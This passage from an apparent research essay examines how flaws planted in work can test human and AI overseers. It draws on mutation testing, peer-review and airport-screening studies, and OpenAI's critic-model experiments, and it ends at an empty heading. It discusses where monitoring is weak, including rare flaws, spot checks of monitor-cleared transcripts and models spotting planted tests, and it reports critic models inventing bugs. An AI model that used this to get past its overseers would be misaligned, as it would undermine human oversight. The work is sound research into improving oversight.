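*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults in Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency. Earlier researchers had isolated 38 faults that developers corrected during testing and use. Andrews and his co-authors generated over 11,000 mutants of Space and ran every tenth one. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585.

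On average, a suite killed 75% of the mutants and detected 77% of the real faults. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many suites, but too small to matter in practice.

They also examined seven much smaller programs, known as the Siemens suite, in which ten people had planted faults by hand and tried to make them as realistic as possible. Depending on the program, the test suites killed 90% to 99% of the mutants but detected only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. The average gap was 22 percentage points. A testing method judged by the hand-planted faults would therefore look worse than its mutation score suggests.

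A randomly chosen test exposed the average planted fault in the Siemens programs 3.5% of the time, compared with 14% for the average real fault in Space. Andrews and colleagues think people struggle to judge how detectable a fault is, but they also report a simpler explanation for the gap. The researchers who created the Siemens faults had discarded about 38% of the original set because at least 350 tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch.

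The comparison can't separate the effect of planting by hand from the effect of the filter, especially since no program had both real and hand-planted faults. But the filter alone is enough to make planted faults harder than natural ones. Ebadian and colleagues applied a similar filter to their experiment designs by dropping the pairs that a panel of models found easy.

On Space, the average scores on mutants and real faults matched closely, but individual suites ranged from 65% to 82% on the mutants and from 53% to 97% on the real faults. With only 38 real faults, much of this spread could be chance. Akbar Siami Namin and Sahitya Kakarla later used a different mutation tool on the same program and faults, and found only a weak correlation between the two scores.

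These findings are compatible because two averages can agree even if the suites that do best on mutants are not the ones that do best on real faults. The suites were also random draws of equal size from one pool, so they probably differed little in quality, which would leave little for a correlation to detect. A test with planted flaws could therefore get overseers' average detection rate about right and still be a poor guide to which of several similar overseers is best.

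*Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, a follow-up by Andrews, Briand and colleagues, found that mutants also predicted the detection of real faults when the researchers chose test suites to cover a given share of the code instead of at random. The paper suggests adjusting the mutants to the setting by keeping only the hardest ones if a program has already been through extensive review, because mostly hard faults will be left. The same advice would apply to an AI system's work if training has already removed the errors that reviewers notice, though researchers would first need some idea of how hard the remaining errors are to detect.

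### The faults that mutants miss

One program with 38 faults is a narrow basis for a general claim. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs, with 321,000 lines in total, and generated 230,000 mutants.

To test for coupling, they use the fact that developers who discover a fault usually fix it and add or strengthen a test that would have exposed it. This gives two versions of the test suite that differ only in that test, a weaker one that misses the real fault and a stronger one that detects it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the stronger suite should also kill at least one mutant that the weaker suite didn't.

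The new test killed additional mutants for 73% of the real faults. For the other 95 faults (27%), it killed no additional mutants, so a developer relying on the mutation score would have seen no benefit from adding a test that caught a real fault.

Just and colleagues examined each of these 95 faults by hand and judged that stronger versions of existing operators would deal with 25 of them. In one case, a programmer had used the wrong one of two very similar library methods, so the program searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. Another 7 faults needed new operators, such as one that removes a call to a method that makes text safe to display on a web page.

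For the remaining 63 faults, they could see no suitable operator:

| Kind of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or overcomplicated algorithm | 37 |
| Extra code that should not be there | 7 |
| Call to a similar but wrong method within the program | 5 |
| Numerical errors, such as overflow | 4 |
| Faults that depend on the context of the code | 4 |
| Broken assumptions about how a library works | 3 |
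| A specific wrong value | 3 |

Some of these are tiny edits. One program called the method for a percentage where it needed the one for a cumulative percentage, and the two names differ by only three letters. Another tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. The algebra is sound, but a computer rounds a small enough product to zero even when neither number is zero. Even a small fault can be impossible to produce from a list of standard edits, because writing it requires some knowledge of what the program is for.

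The 73% may also be higher than developers would see in practice. Just and colleagues generated their mutants from the *fixed* version of each program. If the original fault was a missing check, the fixed version contains that check, and a mutation operator can delete or alter it. A developer who doesn't yet know about the fault has only the faulty version, which has no check to mutate.

The real faults were a selected group as well. The researchers began with 1,179 revisions that appeared to fix a bug and ended with 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. Somebody had found, reported and fixed every one of these faults. The researchers cite earlier work that found no link between a fault's type and whether developers' records connect it to a fix. That is some reassurance about the types of fault included, but it doesn't address faults that nobody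 has found.

A new test may kill more mutants just because it runs code that no earlier test ran. Of the 480 tests that developers had added or strengthened, 222 ran such code, and 94% of these killed additional mutants (28 on average). The other 258 ran only code that the suite already covered, and 59% of these killed additional mutants (2 on average). So the number of mutants killed still reflects better testing of code that the suite already runs, but much more weakly.

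Just and colleagues then used automatic tools to generate about 35,000 test suites and asked whether the suites that detected a real fault also had higher mutation scores. For each pair of suites, they counted only the mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that detected the fault scored significantly higher for 182 of the 194 faults that the researchers could analyse. In four of the five programs, detection of real faults also correlated more strongly with mutation score than with the share of statements run.

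### The effect of test suite size

Just and colleagues controlled for which code the tests ran, but not for how many tests there were. A suite with 1,000 tests will usually kill more mutants and detect more real faults than a suite with 10. Across suites of different sizes, the number of mutants killed and the number of real faults detected will therefore rise together, even if mutants have little to do with real faults.

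Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, tried to remove this effect, using 231 of the Java faults from the same collection and 68 faults from four C programs. They sampled 10,000 test suites of random sizes and measured the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the real fault. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared only suites of the same size, again sampling 10,000 for each size, the correlations dropped to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

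In the same paper, Papadakis and colleagues also found that the tenth of suites with the highest mutation scores at a given size detected real faults more often than random suites of that size. The average improvement was 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults, though there was no significant improvement for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults. A developer who writes tests to kill more mutants will still probably catch more real faults, but a moderate difference in mutation score between two suites is weak evidence of which is better.

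Both can be true partly because most mutants are irrelevant to any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues compared each mutant with the real fault by checking whether the same tests exposed both. For half the faults, at least one mutant had a similarity of 90% or more, where 100% means identical behaviour. But fewer than 1% of the mutants represented the real faults well, and the rest added noise to the score. A test suite with a very high score will have killed the few relevant mutants along with the many irrelevant ones, while a suite with a middling score may have missed them.

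Fixing the size of the suites also narrows the range of mutation scores, which weakens any correlation. Large suites tend to kill more mutants, while random suites of the same size tend to have similar scores. For the same reason, entrance exam results may barely predict grades among the students a university has admitted. Researchers still disagree about how to separate the effects of size from those of the tests' quality. The low correlations show that mutation scores are poor at distinguishing between otherwise similar suites, but the scores may be better at distinguishing a careful suite from a careless one.

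### Mutants written by language models

Mutation testing was long used mainly in research because the tools could not handle large, complex systems. Now they can, and one dataset on how developers respond to mutants covers almost 15 million of them. As these numbers grow, it becomes more important to identify which mutants are worth a developer's attention.

Language models are one way to make better mutants. A mutation operator changes a symbol without any information about what the program does, whereas a language model can use the surrounding code, comments and method names to choose a mistake that a programmer might make.

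Using language models to write mutants may help most with faults like the 95 that Just and colleagues found were not coupled to mutants. One of these came from confusing a percentage with a cumulative percentage. Just and colleagues explain that a mutation operator could not handle such cases without replacing every method call with every possible alternative, which would produce an unmanageable number of mutants. A language model could choose just the alternative that someone is likely to confuse with the right method. Swapped arguments and forgotten calls are similar cases.

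The 37 faults with wrong algorithms are harder to judge. A model can write a plausible but wrong algorithm, but there are many ways to get an algorithm wrong, and the model's may fail on completely different inputs from the programmer's.

For this reason, a mutant that looks realistic may not behave like a real fault. It can pass every test that the real fault fails, while a crude symbol swap that no programmer would make can fail exactly the same tests. To show that model-written mutants are closer to real faults, researchers would need to repeat the coupling test by checking whether the test that exposed the real fault kills any additional mutants from the model. They would also need to compare equal numbers of mutants, because a larger set is more likely to include one that matches.

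The 357 Java faults have been public for more than a decade, which complicates this comparison because a language model may have seen both the faults and their fixes during training. If it reproduces memorised bugs, its mutants will look more realistic than they would on new code.

Model-written mutants also lack one of the main advantages of operators, which is reproducibility. Andrews and colleagues favoured mutation over planting faults by hand partly because researchers can describe the operators exactly, so others can repeat the experiment. A language model's mutants depend on its instructions, and a different model may produce a very different set. Some will not compile, some will duplicate each other, and some will be equivalent to the original, which is harder to spot when the model has rewritten several lines.

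Language models can therefore probably plant kinds of fault that standard mutation operators can't. This doesn't mean that those faults are as hard to detect as real ones, which could depend on the model, the instructions and the code.

### From test suites to overseers

The reason the coupling effect works for test suites often doesn't apply to a reader. If the effect did hold for overseers, one who caught every simple planted flaw would also catch the complex natural ones, and nobody would need to imagine those in advance. This makes it the most attractive part of this research for anyone who wants to test overseers.

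A test runs the program and checks the result, so it can fail whatever the cause of the error. If `largest([1, 3, 2])` returns 1, the test fails whether the cause is a reversed comparison or a thoroughly flawed algorithm. This is why a test written to catch a simple fault can also catch a complicated one.

A reader usually works through the steps, so an overseer can catch the leak in the cancer analysis by reading the description of the selection step and noticing that it was done in the wrong order. There is no general reason to expect someone who is good at spotting this problem to be good at spotting other causes of inflated accuracy, such as patients who appear twice in the data.

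Suppose the overseer instead tries the model on a large group of new patients. If the accuracy falls from 84% to 55%, the overseer has good reason to reject the analysis, and would have had the same reason if duplicate patients had inflated the figure. Because this check works much more like a software test, the coupling effect is more plausible for overseers who rerun code, repeat calculations or collect new data than for those who only read. Researchers should probably report the two kinds of checking separately. Even the more active kind will miss a planted flaw that doesn't change the result, just as a test suite misses an equivalent mutant.

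Mutation testing also differs from overseer testing in how catches are scored. A test suite kills a mutant when any test fails, even if the failure doesn't identify the flaw. This is fair because the original program passed the same tests, so the planted change must have caused the failure. That reasoning doesn't hold for tests that give random results, which Just and colleagues removed. An overseer may reject work for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw, so researchers need the stricter rules for counting catches. An overseer may also reject a piece of work once and accept it later.

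A flaw isn't necessarily as hard for readers to catch as it is for tests. Knight and Ammann's mean time to failure and the measurements by Andrews and colleagues both depend on how often a fault affects the output. Changing ">" to ">=" may affect the output only when two numbers are equal, so most tests will miss it, but a reader who knows the rule the program is supposed to follow might see it at once. A test with a known answer easily catches a wrong formula that corrupts every output, but someone who has only the formula to look at can find the error very hard to spot. So even if test suites catch mutants and real faults at similar rates, readers may not. To find out, someone has to show readers both kinds of fault, as researchers have done with AI reviewers of hardware code.

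Software testing also differs from AI oversight in that developers can respond to a miss by writing a test that kills the surviving mutant, and that test will check for the same failure every time it runs. An overseer who is told about a missed leak may look for leaks next time, or only for leaks in that particular step. If the researcher then plants the same sort of leak again, the detection rate will rise, even though the overseer may be no better at finding other flaws.

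The problem of test suite size does carry over, with effort in place of the number of tests. An overseer who spends three hours on an analysis will probably find more flaws, both planted and natural, than one who spends ten minutes. An AI reviewer that writes 50 comments on a paper will probably find more of both than one that writes 5. If researchers compare overseers without holding time or the number of comments fixed, the two detection rates will tend to rise together even when the planted flaws are nothing like the natural ones.

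## Planted errors in tests of human reviewers and inspectors

People's attention varies with how many flaws they expect and whether they think someone is testing them, whereas a test suite runs the same checks every time. Medical journals and airports have tested people with planted errors, and psychologists have measured how often people miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

### Manuscripts with deliberate errors

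In 1998, Baxt and colleagues put 10 major and 13 minor errors into a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, but only about 7% recommended accepting the paper.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that had already been reviewed and accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. According to *The Peer Review Process* (2024), nobody found more than five. The trial also tested hiding the authors' names from reviewers and requiring reviewers to sign their reports. Neither significantly affected the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Hiding the names may have made reviewers more lenient, since it roughly halved the odds that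 they would recommend rejection (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.3 to 1.0).

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials of training, including one at the *BMJ*, and found no effect on the overall quality of reviewers' reports, though results varied a lot between trials.

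Reviewers in all three studies reported between a quarter and a third of the main planted errors, but they may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s altered papers. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, which they never requested. She suspects that many reviewers did the same because they saw their job as judging the paper and had no reason to list every error.

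This is a good objection to treating the counts as a measure of what reviewers can find, but it can't explain all the misses. Reviewers who did not reject a paper can't have stopped early because they had already found enough to reject it, yet in the trial by Schroter and colleagues they found fewer errors than the reviewers who did reject. The most commonly detected error was biased randomisation, a fault in how the study assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

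Researchers who test overseers of AI work can reduce this ambiguity by planting only one flaw in each piece. They could also ask the overseer to list every flaw, though that may make the overseer search harder than usual.

### Fictional weapons in airport scanners

The journal trials were one-off experiments, but airports routinely plant fictional threats in live work. Their system, called *threat image projection*, works much like the artificial radar events that inspired Weinberg to propose error seeding. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. When the screener flags the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional.

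Real threats are so rare that, without fictional ones, baggage screeners would get almost no feedback on how well they detect threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports also use the results to identify weak performers. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who catches too few fictional threats has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

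Continuous planting also produces far more data than most experiments. In a study at a European airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. The system had shown each fictional item an average of 376 times in a year, so the researchers could estimate how often screeners missed each gun or knife. A researcher who plants only 50 flaws can learn little about any one of them.

The projected images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of them, with at least 12 ratings for each image. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images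 overall, including 65% of those that showed the weapon among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

If screeners can recognise an inserted image, they might catch it without being good at finding weapons. The hit rate would then be too high, and screeners might learn to look for editing faults instead of threats. An earlier study based on interviews and observation reported that screeners recognise some of the images. The ratings don't show how often this happens at work, because the raters knew that every image contained a fictional threat and could press a button to highlight it.

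Unrealistic images could have inflated the airport's hit rate by at most about six percentage points, provided that the raters noticed the same problems as screeners at work. If screeners caught all of the 34% of images that looked unrealistic, they must still have caught (88 − 34) ÷ 66, or about 82%, of the others to reach 88% overall. The hit rate doesn't show whether the realistic images are as hard to spot as a carefully hidden weapon.

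The same calculation would work for flaws planted in AI-written analyses. Reviewers could mark which flaws look artificial, and the researcher could calculate the detection rate without those flaws.

### Why people miss rare targets

Threat image projection also makes threats more common. This matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using a laboratory version of baggage screening. Participants looked for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

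The earlier arithmetic on rare flaws assumed that an overseer's detection rate stays the same as prevalence falls. If overseers behaved like these participants, they would catch 93% of the flaws in a test where half the pieces were flawed. Among 10,000 ordinary analyses, 100 of them flawed, the researcher would then expect an overseer to miss 7 flawed analyses, but the overseer would miss 30.

Professional experience doesn't remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport screeners. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a *Scientific American* article by researchers who studied breast screening, suggests that the effect might explain about half of the cancers that radiologists miss.

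The frequency of each *type* of target also seems to matter. In *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the Association for Psychological Science describes a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. An overseer may likewise overlook a rare kind of flaw even if flawed analyses are common.

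The effect has several explanations. When people rarely find anything, they may give up sooner or want more evidence before they report a target. In easy searches, they sometimes press "absent" out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting them correct their answers fixes this but doesn't help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the effect mostly to lapses of attention.

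The effect is also difficult to get rid of. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review many earlier attempts:

| Attempted remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Show people which parts of the image they haven't looked at | No improvement |
| Make people wait before they answer | Effect remained |
| Show half the items at a time | Effect remained |
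| Film people while they search | Better detection overall, but the effect remained |
| Have two people search | Mixed results |
| Ask which item looks *most like* the target | Effect disappeared |

Asking an overseer to name the most suspicious step in every analysis would be an easy way to copy the last remedy. But the overseer would then name a step even in sound analyses, and someone would have to decide whether each one was a real flaw. When other researchers added this second decision to the visual task, the prevalence effect came back.

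Inserting bursts of frequent targets did help people find rare ones. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers added ten blocks of 40 images, with targets in half the images, and told participants whether they were right. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms, and the effect of such bursts wears off after a few dozen images.

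### How planting changes the search

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets throughout the task, as airports do. Participants looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, increased the share of Ts that participants found in the original 250.

In a second experiment, participants looked for either a T among Ls or an O among Qs. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed a pattern that may explain this result: people didn't look at more items in total, but at first they looked more at items that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often.

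A fourth experiment compared searching with and without feedback. Even without feedback, people got better at finding the letter that was planted most often, so seeing a target more often seems to be enough to make people look for it. With feedback, they also improved somewhat on the less common letter.

A company that keeps planting leaks in live AI work could therefore lead its staff to look for leaks in particular, even if nobody tells them which ones they missed. It could guard against this by varying the planted flaws and reserving some types for occasional tests.

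Becker and colleagues used simple letters designed to have nothing in common. They think planting varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of it, but nobody has established this. An overseer who has just missed a leak might likewise become more careful about data handling in general.

Chen and Howe found a different problem when they tested planted targets as a replacement for having two people read every breast scan. Their participants, mostly students, searched artificial images for simulated tumours. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers added enough images with tumours to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the extra images, since a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

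The second arrangement probably found more of the tumours, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People had become more willing to report a tumour without getting better at recognising one. False alarms stayed very rare in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, probably because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks straight at it. Many flaws in AI work are harder to recognise, as the tumours were. For example, a questionable choice of baseline can look much like a reasonable one. An overseer tested on a set full of flaws may therefore both catch more flaws and raise more false alarms than in ordinary work.

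### Testing people who review AI work

The prevalence effect was found in tasks where people search images for seconds at a time. Reviewing an analysis may take hours and requires following an argument, so the size of the effect could be quite different. The effect also depends on flaws being rare. If a third of an AI system's analyses contain errors, a test with errors in half of the analyses is fairly realistic, but a test with sabotage in half of them is not.

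A researcher could plant flaws at their natural rate if that rate were known, but collecting enough of them would take a long time when flaws are rare. Anthropic's staff review an estimated 50 transcripts a week. Planting flaws in half of them would provide 50 planted flaws in two weeks, whereas planting them in 1% would take nearly two years to provide as many. A compromise is to give some overseers a set with many flaws and others a set with few, using the same kinds of flaw in both, and measure how much the detection rate falls when flaws are rarer.

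It is less clear how much knowing about a test changes people's behaviour. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, one group received the paper in the usual way without knowing about the study. The researchers combined this group's results with those of a similar group that did know, and the combined results were no better or worse than anyone else's. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans (1998) also left some reviewers unaware of their trial, which covered 527 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, and saw no sign that knowing about it changed the reviews.

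This is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer who knows about a study of peer review doesn't necessarily know that the manuscript contains planted errors, which is a much more useful hint. Chen and Howe gave their participants this hint, but they also raised the prevalence, so they can't separate the two effects. A better test would keep prevalence the same and tell only half the overseers that some of the flaws are planted.

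For AI overseers, most of this is inference. A model that reads each analysis in a fresh session doesn't remember the previous ones, so it can't become complacent after a long run of sound work. It might still have learned in training to expect a certain share of work to be flawed. If half its training examples were flawed, for instance, it may report too many flaws in ordinary work. If a model reads many analyses in one session, the earlier ones could affect how it judges the later ones.

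Ebadian and colleagues found that telling models a flaw has been planted helps them. A model might also detect the planting from signs of editing, much as screeners recognise a badly placed gun as a test. Planting flaws in live work would change a model only if someone used the results to retrain it or rewrite its instructions.

When a person works with an AI model, the model affects how often the person sees flaws. Someone who reviews only the transcripts an AI monitor has flagged will see flaws fairly often, which should help them stay alert. But someone who spot-checks the transcripts the monitor has cleared will hardly ever see one, so the prevalence effect is likely to be strongest there. These spot checks are also the only chance to catch what the monitor missed, so researchers should test them separately, using planted flaws that the monitor has missed.

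## Flaws planted by people in AI answers

In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI had contractors plant flaws in summaries and computer code, then measured how many of the flaws other people and AI models found. The AI models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The studies still matter because they show what happens when people try to plant hard-to-find flaws, and because the 2024 study compared planted bugs with bugs ChatGPT had produced by itself.

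### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a *critic*, an AI model that comments on errors in a piece of work, and tested whether its comments helped people find flaws. The work consisted of summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One example summary places the story in a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the kingdom is in a video game.

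For each question, a contractor wrote an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that readers would take a long time to notice. It might contradict a hard-to-find part of the text, or omit an important detail that was easy to overlook. It usually had only one flaw, which the contractor also wrote down.

Six other people then each looked for flaws in a single summary. Two got the misleading summary, two got the honest one, and two got one written by an AI model. In each pair, one person worked alone and the other saw eight comments from the critic, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Nobody had a time limit.

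People working alone found the planted flaw in 27% of the misleading summaries, and people with the critic's comments found it in 45%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the two groups are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 32 points, so the critic probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI noted that summarising isn't difficult for people and that its models were no better at it than people were. The Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* called the study probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic domain, but described the help as only "a little bit".

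Planted flaws helped show whether the critic led people to real flaws or only made them object more. People with the critic's help objected to 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, but someone who reads eight criticisms may accept some bad ones. Accepting bad criticisms doesn't explain why more people with help found a flaw that the summary's writer had put there on purpose. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged 71% of the objections from people with help to be valid, compared with 73% from people without it, so the additional objections were not noticeably worse.

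Overall, people with help listed about 50% more flaws. This is in the same range as the improvement on planted flaws, where the share found rose by two thirds, from 27% to 45%. The 50% increase doesn't give a detection rate for natural flaws, though, because nobody knows how many there were. The number found would rise by half if people went from finding 10% of them to 15%, or from 60% to 90%.

Saunders and colleagues also found that natural flaws became harder to find as models improved. People found something to criticise in over 85% of the weakest models' summaries and under 70% of the best models' summaries, partly because the better models' summaries had fewer flaws. But even among summaries in which a person had found a flaw, the larger models' summaries were harder to criticise usefully. A fixed set of planted flaws doesn't get harder to find, so as the AI system under review improves,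 a detection rate measured on that set may come to overstate how many natural flaws the overseer catches.

### Bugs in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on specific passages of Python code. ChatGPT had written the code in response to requests from OpenAI's training data.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. Its code checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. The path of a file in a folder called `/safedir2` starts the same way, so the function would open that file too. CriticGPT identified this natural flaw.

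Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT so that each bug's location would be known. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code, and this explanation later served as the answer key. The contractor also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for them and for the critics.

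### What planting against a critic does to the result

The rule is fairly lenient. If the critic catches a bug with probability *c* each time and the three attempts are independent, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − *c*³:

| Chance that the critic catches the bug in one attempt | Chance that the bug passes the check |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 3% |

The check therefore mostly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches, but it can still change the detection rate a lot. Suppose the critic catches half of the bugs 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. After the check, the easy bugs make up only 22% of the set, and the critic's detection rate falls to 43%.

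Suppose a person catches 50% of the bugs in each group. The check doesn't change their score, so they look better than the critic, even though the critic caught more of the original bugs. The distortion is smaller if the person struggles with the same bugs as the critic, because then both scores fall.

Planting flaws against a critic therefore makes it hard to compare that critic fairly with anyone else, and the resulting detection rate doesn't apply to ordinary flaws. Researchers can still use the method to test people who spot-check work that an AI monitor has cleared. The critic must then be the monitor those people rely on, and it must miss the flaw in the run that clears the work, since missing it in one run out of three isn't enough.

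### Scoring the reviews

A contractor saw four reviews of the same code side by side without knowing who or what had written them. The contractor also saw a description of the inserted bug and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each review pointed it out. A rating of 1 meant the review definitely missed the bug, 4 meant the contractor was unsure, and 7 meant the review definitely included it. If the code contained several inserted bugs, the contractor rated each one separately.

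Raters also judged whether the review missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a trivial complaint, and whether it contained a "fake problem", meaning a bug that didn't exist. They agreed with each other much more about whether a review had found the inserted bug than about any of these. This is a practical advantage of planting flaws, because anyone who can understand the bug's description can check whether a review mentions it. To judge whether a review missed any severe problem, a rater has to know about all the severe problems.

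Knowing about a bug also helped raters agree on which of two reviews was better overall. They often disagreed about reviews of ordinary low-rated code, where they had no known bug to refer to.

### How people and critics compared

The human reviewers were contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when instructed to review the code, still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

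The check against a critic removed bugs that AI models find easy, so it can't explain this result. Without the check, the models' lead over people would probably have been larger. But the check may have exaggerated CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was the critic used to check much of CriticGPT's training data, and the test bugs came from the same process.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results. The most important is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews than the models, with fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers add that some people could surely beat these models. The study compared CriticGPT with the reviewers OpenAI was actually using, and a specialist might have done much better.

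### Catching more bugs by inventing more

Review length matters because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the planted bug, but also more likely to invent bugs and make trivial complaints. In the file example, CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, though the request hadn't asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

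They built a way to adjust this balance. For each piece of code, the critic produced 28 candidate reviews, and a program chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticised.

Another model, trained on contractors' ratings, predicted the quality. CriticGPT criticised two passages on average with a small bonus and five with the largest. Raising the bonus made its reviews more comprehensive but also increased the number of false claims. Someone could therefore change this critic's detection rate considerably without making it any better at judging code.

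When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. At no setting could CriticGPT alone match their comprehensiveness with as few false claims. Reviews by people working alone contained even fewer false claims. The researchers don't know which balance between comprehensiveness and false claims would be best for training an AI system, and testing this directly would have meant repeating the whole training process at each setting.

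### Planted bugs and bugs that someone had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on natural bugs, which came from code that a contractor had given a low score during ChatGPT's ordinary training while pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than these previously caught ones, and raters judged them more severe.

It would be easy to conclude that the inserted bugs were harder than natural bugs in general. But every bug in the natural set had already been caught by someone, and the bugs that people catch are on average the easier ones. The size of this bias depends on how much natural bugs vary. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer catches a particular bug. The detection rate on all natural bugs is the average of *p*. A bug enters the set of caught bugs with probability *p*, so a second reviewer with the same abilities will have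 a detection rate on that set of

average of *p*² ÷ average of *p* = average of *p* + (variance of *p* ÷ average of *p*).

Unless all bugs are equally hard, a second reviewer will catch a larger share of the bugs already caught than of natural bugs in general. For example, if people catch 80% of the easier half of natural bugs and 20% of the harder half, they catch 50% overall. Of the bugs already caught, 80% are easy ones, and a second reviewer will catch 68% of them all. If people then caught 60% of a set of planted bugs, those bugs would be harder than the caught bugs but easier than natural bugs in general. The study's comparison can't rule this out.

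The difference in severity is more convincing. The bugs in the natural set were probably more serious than the average natural bug, because the contractors had given that code a low score, yet the inserted bugs were even more severe. People who plant bugs probably don't spend much effort on harmless ones, so a test made of their bugs will contain too few of the small defects that an overseer sees every day.

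CriticGPT's advantage over people was smaller on the natural set, which contained previously caught bugs. Contractors preferred the AI models' reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's about 63% of the time for previously caught ones. These preferences also depend on style and false claims, so they don't translate into detection rates. Part of the drop would be expected if people find previously caught bugs easier. Part may also come from CriticGPT's training, which mostly used inserted bugs. The researchers report that a version of CriticGPT without the search over candidate reviews had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Becker and colleagues found a similar effect in people searching for letters.

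Training on planted bugs still helped. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both the planted and the previously caught bugs, according to automatic scoring by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters disagree more when there is no known bug, so the critic has less reliable ratings to learn from.

### Natural flaws that the first person missed

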